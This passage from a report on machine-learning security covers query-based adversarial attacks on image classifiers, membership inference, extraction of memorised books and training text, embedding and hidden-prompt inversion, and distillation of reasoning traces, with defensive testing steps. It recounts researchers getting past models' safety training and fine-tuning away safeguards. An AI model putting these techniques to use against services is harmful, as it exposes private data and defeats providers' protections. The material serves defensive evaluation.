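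The resulting changes were about as small as those from strong white-box attacks. But the search took an average of 1.2 million queries to finish against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. An attacker can stop earlier if the change only has to be hard to see. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries the picture clearly showed a cat, but the classifier still labeled it a Dalmatian.

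Brendel and colleagues tried the attack on two Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers ignored them and used only the top-ranked name. They fooled both models on a handful of images. Most of these attacks needed larger changes to the image than those on ImageNet classifiers, and some left slightly visible noise. The paper gives no success rate or query count for this test.

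The Boundary Attack wastes many queries, because it learns little from a step that it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. It finds the boundary by bisection, the halving search described earlier for small classifiers. Here the attacker searches among blends of the original, labelled "dog", and the starting image, labelled "wolf".
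2. It sends about 100 copies of the boundary image, each with a different faint noise pattern. The attacker adds the patterns that gave "wolf" and subtracts those that gave "dog". The result points roughly into the "wolf" region.
3. It moves the image in that direction, halving the step if the label goes back to "dog". Then it returns to bisection.

Querying the model with a noisy copy reveals only which side of the boundary that copy is on. But about half the copies should fall on each side, so each query yields nearly one bit of information.

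The researchers compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows the typical change to each number in the image, in levels out of 255, for the median image:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 54.5 | 25.5 |
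| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 26.9 | 7.2 |

After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had fooled the classifier with a typical change of 6 levels or less on close to half of the images. Good targeted examples took 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 1,000 queries would take 33 seconds, 20,000 would take 11 minutes, and the 1.2 million queries of a full Boundary Attack would take 11 hours.

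### Preparing the attack on another model

An attacker can do most of the search for inputs that fool a service on their own model, where queries are free and unmonitored. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one model also fools another. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) reports transfer between neural networks with very different structures that were trained on similar data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also found it between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees.

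In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a substitute model on labels from the target. They began by asking the target to label 100 or 150 images of handwritten digits and training the substitute on the results. They then found which small change to each image would most affect the substitute's output, made those changes, and sent the new images to the target for labelling. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 images became 6,400 after six rounds. Finally, they used a white-box method to make adversarial examples for the substitute and sent them to the target.

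They tested this on three commercial services that trained models for customers. In each case the researchers uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits, MNIST, and attacked the model that the service built from it:

| Service | Label queries to train the substitute | Adversarial examples that fooled the service |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 800 | 88.94% |
| MetaMind, starting from 100 handmade digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
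| MetaMind, starting from 150 MNIST digits | 9,600, if every round doubled the set | 84.24% |

After training, the substitute can produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries. Papernot and colleagues made 10,000 for each service, so 800 queries works out to less than one query for every ten examples. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate either, since the one trained from handmade digits classified only 67% of test images correctly and most of its adversarial examples still transferred.

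These rates are for small grey images in ten classes, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, far more than in the ImageNet tests. Transfer was less reliable on harder tasks. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried substitute attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the better of two versions succeeded on 76.1% of untargeted attempts but only 11.5% of targeted ones. They considered the method impractical for ImageNet because a suitable substitute would be too large and need too many labelled images.

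An attacker can use existing models instead of training one. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Clarifai that used a group of ImageNet models to prepare its images without querying Clarifai. Only 18% of its targeted examples transferred. That rate may be enough for an attacker with many images to choose from, since each attempt takes only one query.

### Newer attacks and current models

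These methods date from 2016 to 2019, and later work has made the search more efficient. For example, *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two possible directions without locating the boundary exactly. It tries both at the same distance from the original image, and if only one fools the model, it keeps that one. HopSkipJump, by contrast, runs a whole bisection to find a single boundary point.

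*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) presents an attack that learns more from each answer by doing more computation on the attacker's own computer. Two small networks guide the search, and after every query the attack updates one of them 120 times and the other 40 times. The paper tests the attack on Inception-v3 and on ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design now common in vision models. It counts an attack as failed after 10,000 queries, a cap it describes as common practice. ZOO's 2017 budget was nearly 40 times as large.

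*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines two kinds of attack, using other models to guide a search that relies only on the target model's output labels. An attacker can then start with a good guess and use queries only to correct it.

Multimodal models, which accept images and answer in text, are now also targets. A text answer contains no score, but an attacker can still check whether it names the wrong object. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) applies the label-only setting to these models.

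Published success rates on commercial multimodal models vary widely. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) tests an attack meant to change one part of a model's answer about an image while leaving the rest correct. The attack succeeded on 10.6% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 in a test with 500 images, and the paper calls commercial models relatively robust. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which works on stronger transfer attacks, cites an earlier method whose title claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The figures come from different attacks on different models, so neither is a general rate for multimodal services. Success also depends on the goal, and changing a single detail is a narrower goal than causing any wrong description.

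Numeric feedback has also helped automated searches for inputs that defeat the safety training of language models, including models that accept images, as in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026).

### What withholding scores achieves

Withholding scores makes attackers use more queries. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, a targeted attack needed 234 times as many queries when the model returned only the top label as when it returned all the probabilities. When the model returned just the top probability, the attack needed about four times as many. A service that returns several labels in order of likelihood also helps an attacker, who can see the target class move up the list.

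The factor of 234 probably overstates the protection today, because label-only attacks have improved. In targeted tests on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reduced the largest change to any pixel value to about 23 levels for the median image after 20,000 queries, compared with 83 levels for the Boundary Attack. This does not show that 20,000 queries can replace 2.7 million, because Ilyas and colleagues allowed a change of only 13 levels.

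Better search methods can also make up for the loss of scores. HopSkipJump uses only the model's labels, while ZOO uses every probability. Yet after 20,000 queries in an untargeted attack, HopSkipJump's median change to an image was smaller than ZOO's average change after up to 384,000. The two papers used different classifiers and images, so the comparison is rough. Still, if a provider had withheld scores in 2017 because of ZOO, it would have been relying on attackers needing more queries without them, and that protection had largely gone two years later.

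Withholding scores does nothing against adversarial examples prepared entirely on other models. It also does not make the classifier itself any harder to fool. Adversarial training does, by including adversarial examples with their correct labels in the training data. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared this with two other defences on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 30%:

| Defence | HopSkipJump queries | Success rate |
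|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, which hides the gradient | 1,000 | 86% |
| Majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input | 2,000 | 82% |
| Adversarial training | 50,000 | 11% |

Papernot and colleagues found something similar for adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model. When they attacked a digit classifier using changes of up to 30%, only 1.3% of the examples fooled it if it had been trained on adversarial examples of the same strength, compared with 38.5% if it had been trained on changes of up to 15%. Adversarial training therefore depends on anticipating how large a change the attacker will make. It is also easier on digits than on photographs, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would protect a photo service.

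A provider can also make it harder to find the boundary where the model's label changes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest answering "unknown" when the model has low confidence and limiting queries near the boundary, since their attack relies on sending images close to it. A later section covers how a provider might spot long runs of similar requests.

### Testing a service

Published query counts are for particular classifiers, images and limits. The owner of a service can measure the difference that scores make on their own model:

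1. Choose one harm and define it precisely, for example "a photograph of a handgun passes the marketplace filter". This settles whether the attack is targeted. It should also settle how much the image may change, and people should check some of the altered images, because a numerical limit is only a rough guide to what they will notice.
2. Set a query budget from the service's own prices, rate limits and account rules. Research papers often stop at 10,000 queries, which is a reasonable upper limit if the owner has no better estimate.
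3. Pick at least 200 images that the service currently classifies correctly and that resemble its real traffic. With 200 images, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.
4. Make a test copy of the whole service, including any resizing or compression of images. An alteration that works on the bare model may not survive these steps.
5. Run a label-only attack and a transfer attack from public models. HopSkipJump is available in two free software packages, Foolbox and CleverHans, and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* comes with code for its own attack and the older ones it was compared with.
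6. Turn the scores on and add a score-based attack, such as the random-direction method of Ilyas and colleagues. Use the same images and limits as before. Count an image as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds, because a caller who receives scores can still ignore them.
7. Count every query, including those spent on finding a starting image or training a substitute, and keep the images that were never fooled in the total. A median taken only over successes would make a weak attack look efficient.

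The result should be a success rate at several budgets, since a single figure can hide the effect of the restriction. Suppose the test gave these invented results:

| Queries per image | Success with labels only | Success with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 13% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 97% |

Withholding scores would halve the success rate if other controls keep an attacker to 1,000 queries. If an attacker can send 10,000, most attacks succeed with or without scores, and the owner would do better to lower the query limit or make the model more robust. The 12% success rate on the first query comes from transfer, so neither withholding scores nor a tighter limit per image would reduce it.

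A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Brendel and colleagues warn that weak attacks have led researchers to claim too early that their models were robust. Defensive distillation, for instance, cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples with changes about as small as those needed without distillation. The owner should therefore treat the measured rate as a minimum and repeat the test with newer attacks and whenever the model or its outputs change.

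## Checking what outputs reveal about training data and private inputs

Answers can also expose private information, because developers train models on personal records and users send them private text. A caller may learn whether a given record was in the training data, or work out what a typical member of a class looks like. A caller may also recover passages of a language model's training text, or text that a user or developer supplied in private. These leaks come through different outputs, so the provider has to test for each one separately.

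### Telling whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference does harm when the training set is sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. The attacker must already have the rest of the record.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident on their training records than on new ones, especially when they overfit, meaning that they fit the training records much better than new records. To learn what this difference looks like, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built imitations of the target called shadow models:

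1. The attacker collects records similar to the training data and trains several shadow models on parts of the collection.
2. They run records through the shadow models and mark each set of probabilities "in" or "out". They know which is right because they chose the training records.
3. They train a classifier to tell "in" from "out".
4. They send the target record to the real service once and give the returned probabilities to this classifier.

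Guessing would be right half the time in these tests. On shopping records divided into 100 classes, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against a model trained by Google's service and 74% against Amazon's. It was over 70% accurate on Texas hospital stays. But it did no better than guessing on shopping records divided into only two classes, or on a census model that was about as accurate on new records as on its training records.

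An attacker without similar records can make some up, changing each one until the service classifies it with reasonable confidence. In the test, this took 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million for 30,000 records. A rate limit would slow this version of the attack, but not the one that needs a single query per target. *ML-Leaks* (2018) reduced the resources needed for the attack by using a single shadow model.

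Some records are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them, so high confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data. The likelihood-ratio attack, described in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), therefore uses a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the target record and half without it. The attacker then converts each model's confidence in the correct class, p, to t = ln(p / (1 − p)), the formula used earlier to copy a small classifier, and fits one bell curve to the t values from each half.

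Suppose t averages 5 for the models trained on a photograph and 3 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The service returns a probability of 99.6%, which makes t about 5.5. That value is 20 times as likely if the model was trained on the photograph as if it wasn't, which is good evidence of membership. For an easier photograph with averages of 5.6 and 5.4, the same value would be equally likely in both cases, so it would give the attacker no evidence either way.

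The main tests used 256 shadow models for most data sets. Training one on small photographs took six minutes, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours.

### Why a 1% false positive rate can mislead

In membership inference, the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly calls members, and the true positive rate is the share of members it finds. Average accuracy doesn't separate the two. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that calls a record a member when the model is confident in the right answer. It was 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, but among the 1% of images it considered most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which is little help to someone trying to identify patients whose records were used in training.

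A low false positive rate matters most when few candidates are members. Suppose an attacker has records for 100,000 people, of whom 200 were in the training data:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (invented) | 100 | 998 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 27.6% | 55 | 100 | 36% |
| 0.001% | 11.2% | 22 | 1 | 96% |

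At a 1% false positive rate, ten out of eleven accusations are wrong, even though the attack finds half the members. Carlini and colleagues measured the true positive rates in the last two rows for the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the same test, the older attack by Shokri and colleagues found 1.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and none at 0.001%.

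A provider can test its own classifier against membership inference by setting aside randomly chosen records before training and using them as the non-members. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes at least 10,000 of these records, because even that many yield only about ten false positives. As with adversarial examples, the test gives only a minimum estimate of the risk, since newer attacks may do better. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports finding over 25% more members than strong earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

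### What hiding the probabilities achieves

Shokri and colleagues also tested several defences. One was regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training and so reduces overfitting:

| Defence | Attack accuracy, shopping | Model accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, hospital | Model accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| Only the top probability | 89% | 66% | 82% | 55% |
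| Rounding to one decimal | 89% | 66% | 81% | 55% |
| Label only | 66% | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Moderate regularisation | 77% | 72% | 66% | 56% |
| Strong regularisation | 53% | 63% | 52% | 35% |

Shortening or rounding the list of probabilities barely helped. Returning only labels helped more, but moderate regularisation gave better protection on the hospital data and made both models slightly more accurate on new records. The strongest regularisation nearly stopped the attack but made the hospital model much less accurate.

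Labels still leak information about the training data because a model makes fewer mistakes on its training records. Google's shopping model correctly labelled 99.9% of training records and 65.6% of new ones. An attacker who guessed that every correctly labelled record was in the training data would be right about 67% of the time, but would also wrongly include about two-thirds of the records that weren't.

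A better method measures how much a record must change before the model labels it differently, since training records tend to need larger changes. According to *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), this method matched or beat earlier attacks that used probabilities. On data other than images, label-only attacks came within four percentage points of those earlier attacks with 10,000 queries. These comparisons predate the likelihood-ratio attack, though, and *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks identify few training records at low false positive rates. Withholding probabilities therefore forces attackers to send many more queries, and they can probably identify fewer training records reliably.

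### Doubts about large language models

The same attack on a language model tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to each token. Many of the tests behind the promising early results were flawed. Researchers rarely know what a released model was trained on, so they often used older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. A classifier can separate such texts by their topics and vocabulary without using the model. *SoK* (2024) examined six data sets put together after a model's release and found strong differences of this kind in all of them.

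Much of the attacks' success disappears when members and non-members are properly matched. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested attacks on partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open models. Members were texts the model had already processed, and non-members were texts scheduled for later in training. The paper reports AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. No attack scored significantly above 0.5 on any model tested, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

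One reply is that these attacks were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied the likelihood-ratio attack to language models with up to a billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and it required training many comparison models.

How well these attacks work also depends on the kind of text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on the open OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members by wording and length, and by date and quality where they could. Two attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them compares the model's predictions with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Its AUC was 0.59 on the general text of early training but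 0.78 on text from the later stage, which included curated maths problems. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, which is enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

An AUC of 0.68 is far too low to show that a particular text was in the training data. The attacks also usually need the probability of every token in the candidate text, while the logprobs described earlier cover only the tokens the model writes. Membership inference is therefore a minor risk for a large commercial language model that returns only text. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on a small set of patient letters could be more vulnerable, because it is more likely to overfit.

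### Reconstructing a typical face

Model inversion reconstructs an input from a class. In the best-known demonstration, from 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, using a person's name and the model's confidence scores. The attacker changes an image step by step to raise the score for that name. The score-based search for adversarial examples is similar, but it has to keep the image close to an original.

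The result is a face that the model strongly associates with the name, but it may not match any training photograph. If the model learned from ten photographs of someone with varied lighting and expressions, the search may produce a blurred blend of them. Shokri et al. and Carlini et al. both distinguish this from recovering a training record. The blend can still identify someone when a class contains only one person, as in face recognition. For the class "dog", it would show only features that the model associates with dogs in general.

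Attackers can also use a model to guess a private detail about a person, such as a genetic risk, which is called model inversion. Shokri and colleagues point out that a guess based on a real pattern in the population works equally well for people whose data the developer never used. A provider should therefore try inversion on people inside and outside the training set, and treat only the difference in accuracy as a leak of training data. When the attack reconstructs faces, the provider can ask volunteers to use the reconstructed image to pick the person from a line-up.

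Coarse rounding should slow this search, and returning only labels should slow it further. But the label-only searches described earlier suggest that a patient attacker could sometimes still succeed.

### Training text that language models repeat

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. A passage has to be long to show that it came from the training data, because a model could produce a common phrase by chance. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

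*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the commercial chatbot ChatGPT could leak passages of its training data. When the researchers made it stop behaving like a chatbot, it produced training data 150 times as often as in normal use. The longest passage that the GPT-3.5 version reproduced exactly was slightly over 4,000 characters.

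Two years later, researchers got most of a novel out of some commercial models. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening words of a book and tested how much of the rest they would produce. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

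| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safety training. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the providers. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, even though the team chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried the attack on a novel published after all four models were trained, and it failed on every model. Newer models have replaced these four, so the results don't show how much current models would reproduce.

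A customer who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove some of its safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They tested the models on books not in the fine-tuning data and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that this figure is not valid evidence. The method counts any match of five words or more, combines 100 attempts per excerpt, and uses summaries that may give away some of the wording. But he accepts the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

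Liu and colleagues also break down the matches by length. When they fine-tuned the models on one author and tested them on others, matches covered an average of 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or roughly 3% of a book, were in passages of more than 50 words. Coverage by such passages was highest for *Coraline*, at 68.9% of the book. Fine-tuning can therefore expose a lot of memorised text, but the headline figure greatly overstates how much of a typical book appears in long passages.

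Models repeat training text much less often in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that 17.7% of outputs from Comma, an open model, contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data when the model wrote without a prompt. The rate was 0.9% with generic prompts and 2.1% with specific ones.

Hiding probabilities doesn't prevent this leak, because the leaked material is in the text itself. Output filters, which check an answer before the user sees it, can stop some copying. They lowered some of Gemini's results in tests by Liu and colleagues, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings that avoided Gemini's filter.

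A provider can test for memorised text by sampling passages from its own training data and counting matches of 50 tokens or more in the model's outputs. It should include texts published after training as a control, and report results separately for ordinary use, deliberate attacks and fine-tuned versions.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Many companies keep embeddings of their documents in a searchable database. Some keep only the embeddings, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) showed that this assumption is often wrong. Its method recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes, and the paper recommended protecting embeddings as carefully as the original text.

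The attacker needs an embedding of someone else's text, for example from a stolen database. The attacker uses one model to guess the text, then sends the guess to the service that produced the embedding. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the original and revises the guess to bring the two closer, and these steps repeat. In its strongest reported test, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

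Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried it on newer commercial services, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and up to five corrections. They ignored differences in capital letters and counted these shares as exact matches:

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
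| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The health texts were short requests, not medical records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovers the key meaning of a text without separate training for each embedding model.

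Restricting the embedding service does little here, because it returns each embedding only to the caller who sent the text. The owner should instead control access to the stored embeddings. The owner can also add noise to the embeddings before storing them, but this may make searches less accurate. To test the risk, the owner can run a public version of the attack on invented documents that resemble the real ones, and count the names, dates and diagnoses it recovers. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure recovery of these details, which may matter more to an attacker than the exact wording.

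### Recovering prompts from probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including any hidden instructions from the developer. *Language Model Inversion* trained a second model to recover the prompt from these probabilities. Nazir and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several steps of the answer instead of one. The same pattern that reveals a model's hidden size let them compress these probabilities without losing information. When a version trained on 16 steps was given 32, its prompt recovery rate rose by 5 to 27 percentage points.

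Returning only a few logprobs, computed without logit bias, also makes these attacks harder. But *PTP* (2026) describes a way to train a model to reconstruct prompts from the text of answers alone. An output filter can block an answer that repeats the hidden instructions word for word, but it may miss a paraphrase. Developers should therefore keep passwords and customer data out of those instructions. They can test how much of the remaining instructions leaks by adding invented facts and counting how many an attacker recovers. A later section covers the recovery of hidden reasoning.

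### Limiting what the model learns from one record

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. The usual method caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. It guarantees that, for any set S of possible models:

P(model in S, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, trained without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "member", the left side of the formula is the true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. Ignoring δ, with ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000 and the formula gives no useful limit at that false positive rate, although real attacks may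 still find far fewer members than it allows.

The noise is added during training, so callers can't average it away by repeating queries, and the privacy guarantee holds whether the service returns labels, probabilities or text. Shokri and colleagues warn that a small ε may make the model much less accurate. Duplicate records also weaken the guarantee. Ten copies of a record raise its effective ε from 1 to 10, so differential privacy gives little protection to a popular book that appears many times.

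The table sets this beside the restrictions on outputs:

| Leak | What the caller needs | Effect of restricting outputs | Effect of differential privacy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in a classifier's training data | Probabilities, or many labels | Rounding does little; hard labels raise the number of queries | Limits it for each record |
| Membership in a language model's training data | Usually token probabilities for the candidate text | Returning only text blocks the usual attacks | Limits it for each record |
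| Typical member of a class | Usually confidence scores | Coarse rounding or hard labels should slow it | Protects single records, but not facts about the whole class |
| Memorised text | Text | Filters catch some of it; hiding probabilities does nothing | Reduces it for text that appears rarely |
| Text behind an embedding | The stored embedding | Little effect; control access to the database | None, because the text is an input |
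| Hidden prompt | Probabilities, or text | Short lists and filters help in part | None, because the prompt is an input |

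## Estimating how much a rival can copy from answers and reasoning

In adversarial distillation, a rival trains a student model on a provider's answers. The provider can't withhold those answers, but it can decide how much of the reasoning trace to show, so it needs to know how much adding the reasoning to the training data improves the student.

### From a list of prompts to a trained student

A rival first needs prompts, and public collections supply many of them. OpenThoughts, for example, has 114,000 problems in maths, science, programming and logic. Some rivals write their own prompts for the skill they want to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a post from February 2026, gives an approximate example that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning".

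The rival then sends the prompts, stores the replies and throws out the bad ones. Filtering is easy when a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or code. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two open models answer questions with known answers, let them retry after a mistake, and kept only the correct attempts. This left about 283,000 reasoning traces from each model.

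Next comes fine-tuning, which teaches the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −[ln p(y1 | x) + ln p(y2 | x, y1) + … + ln p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)]

Here x is the prompt, y1 to yn are the tokens the teacher wrote, and p is the probability the student gives to each of them. A token the student gives a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gives 90% adds 0.11. If the rival has the reasoning trace, they put it before the answer, and the student learns to write out its reasoning before answering.

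Many developers continue with reinforcement learning. The student attempts tasks that a program can grade, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The teacher can also write these tasks. According to Anthropic, some laboratories use its models to write tens of thousands of them.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways a rival can get useful text from a teacher model. The simplest are to collect ordinary answers as synthetic training data, or to ask for the reasoning along with the answer. If the provider hides the reasoning, the rival can submit a draft argument and ask the teacher to criticise and improve it. The rival can also ask the teacher to grade the student model's answers and explain its marks in full. A mark out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, far less than a page of text. But because it rates the student's own answers, the rival can use it as a reward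 in reinforcement learning.

Another method in the Forum's brief trains a separate model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student then trains until the discriminator no longer can. The Forum notes that all these methods also have harmless uses. For instance, a company that asks a model to grade its customer-service replies sends much the same requests as a rival that wants to use the model as a grader.

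### What the full reasoning adds

Open models show their reasoning, so outside researchers can measure its value directly. Griot and colleagues trained students on full traces, on the correct answers alone, and on traces that another model had compressed. The table shows accuracy over all their tests for students that learned from Qwen3.5-397B. All of them used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters:

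| Student | Full traces | Compressed to 14% | Compressed to 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |

Full traces gave the best result for every student and both teachers. But compressed traces kept between 42% and 84% of the advantage that full traces had over answers alone. They also cut training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original number, so a rival might compress the traces anyway.

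A provider's summaries may be worth less than these compressed traces. Griot and colleagues told the compressing model to preserve the essential logical steps, but a provider can leave those steps out. A summary's length is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. When the researchers cut off each full trace at the length of its compressed version, the smaller students usually learned less from the cut-off trace than from the compressed one.

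Providers are best placed to run this comparison for commercial models because they have the hidden traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes an internal study of this kind on cybersecurity skills. The company trained two versions of the same pretrained student, one on what users normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions) and the other on the exact reasoning traces.

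OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student model with the exact reasoning traces usually did better than the other student after fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other student did better at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computing power was the student's inference budget, the amount it can use while answering.

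One possible explanation is that students trained on full traces write more and sometimes run out of tokens. In Griot and colleagues' experiments, full-trace students hit the limit of 8,192 tokens on up to 15.4% of questions, while students of 8 or 9 billion parameters trained on compressed traces did so on 1% or fewer.

OpenAI's results support the claim that protecting a model's reasoning matters most against a rival who can use a lot of computing power for each answer. OpenAI reads them more broadly, as a sign that this protection can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. The company had already chosen to hide its models' reasoning, and no one else has checked its results. Outsiders can't repeat the study without the hidden traces.

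### Why one attempt per problem can mislead

Most benchmark scores count one attempt at each problem. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this is the wrong measure for judging a defence. It finds that reinforcement learning improves single attempts more than distillation does, but that distillation is more efficient at expanding the reasoning boundary, the range of problems a model can solve given several attempts.

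If a student solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Imagine two students facing 100 problems:

- The first always solves 60 of them and never solves the rest. It scores 60, however many attempts it gets.
- The second has an even chance on each of 90 problems and no chance on the other ten. It averages 45 with one attempt and about 90 with eight.

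The second student looks worse on a single attempt. But reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward, and the second student produces some on 90 problems, while the first produces them only on the 60 it already solves.

According to the paper, the difference arises because distillation trains the student to cover all the ways the teacher might answer, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on a few that work. A rival who uses both can therefore gain from stolen traces even if they barely change the first score. OpenAI's result fits this account, since the exact traces still helped after reinforcement learning when the student had the most computing power, though one company's study is weak support.

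### Rebuilding the reasoning from the answer

A rival who can't see a model's reasoning can try to write a substitute for it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) call this trace inversion in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. The rival first collects problems, reasoning traces and answers from an open model, the surrogate. Another model shortens these traces into summaries that resemble the commercial provider's. The rival then trains an inversion model to produce a full trace from a problem, summary and answer.

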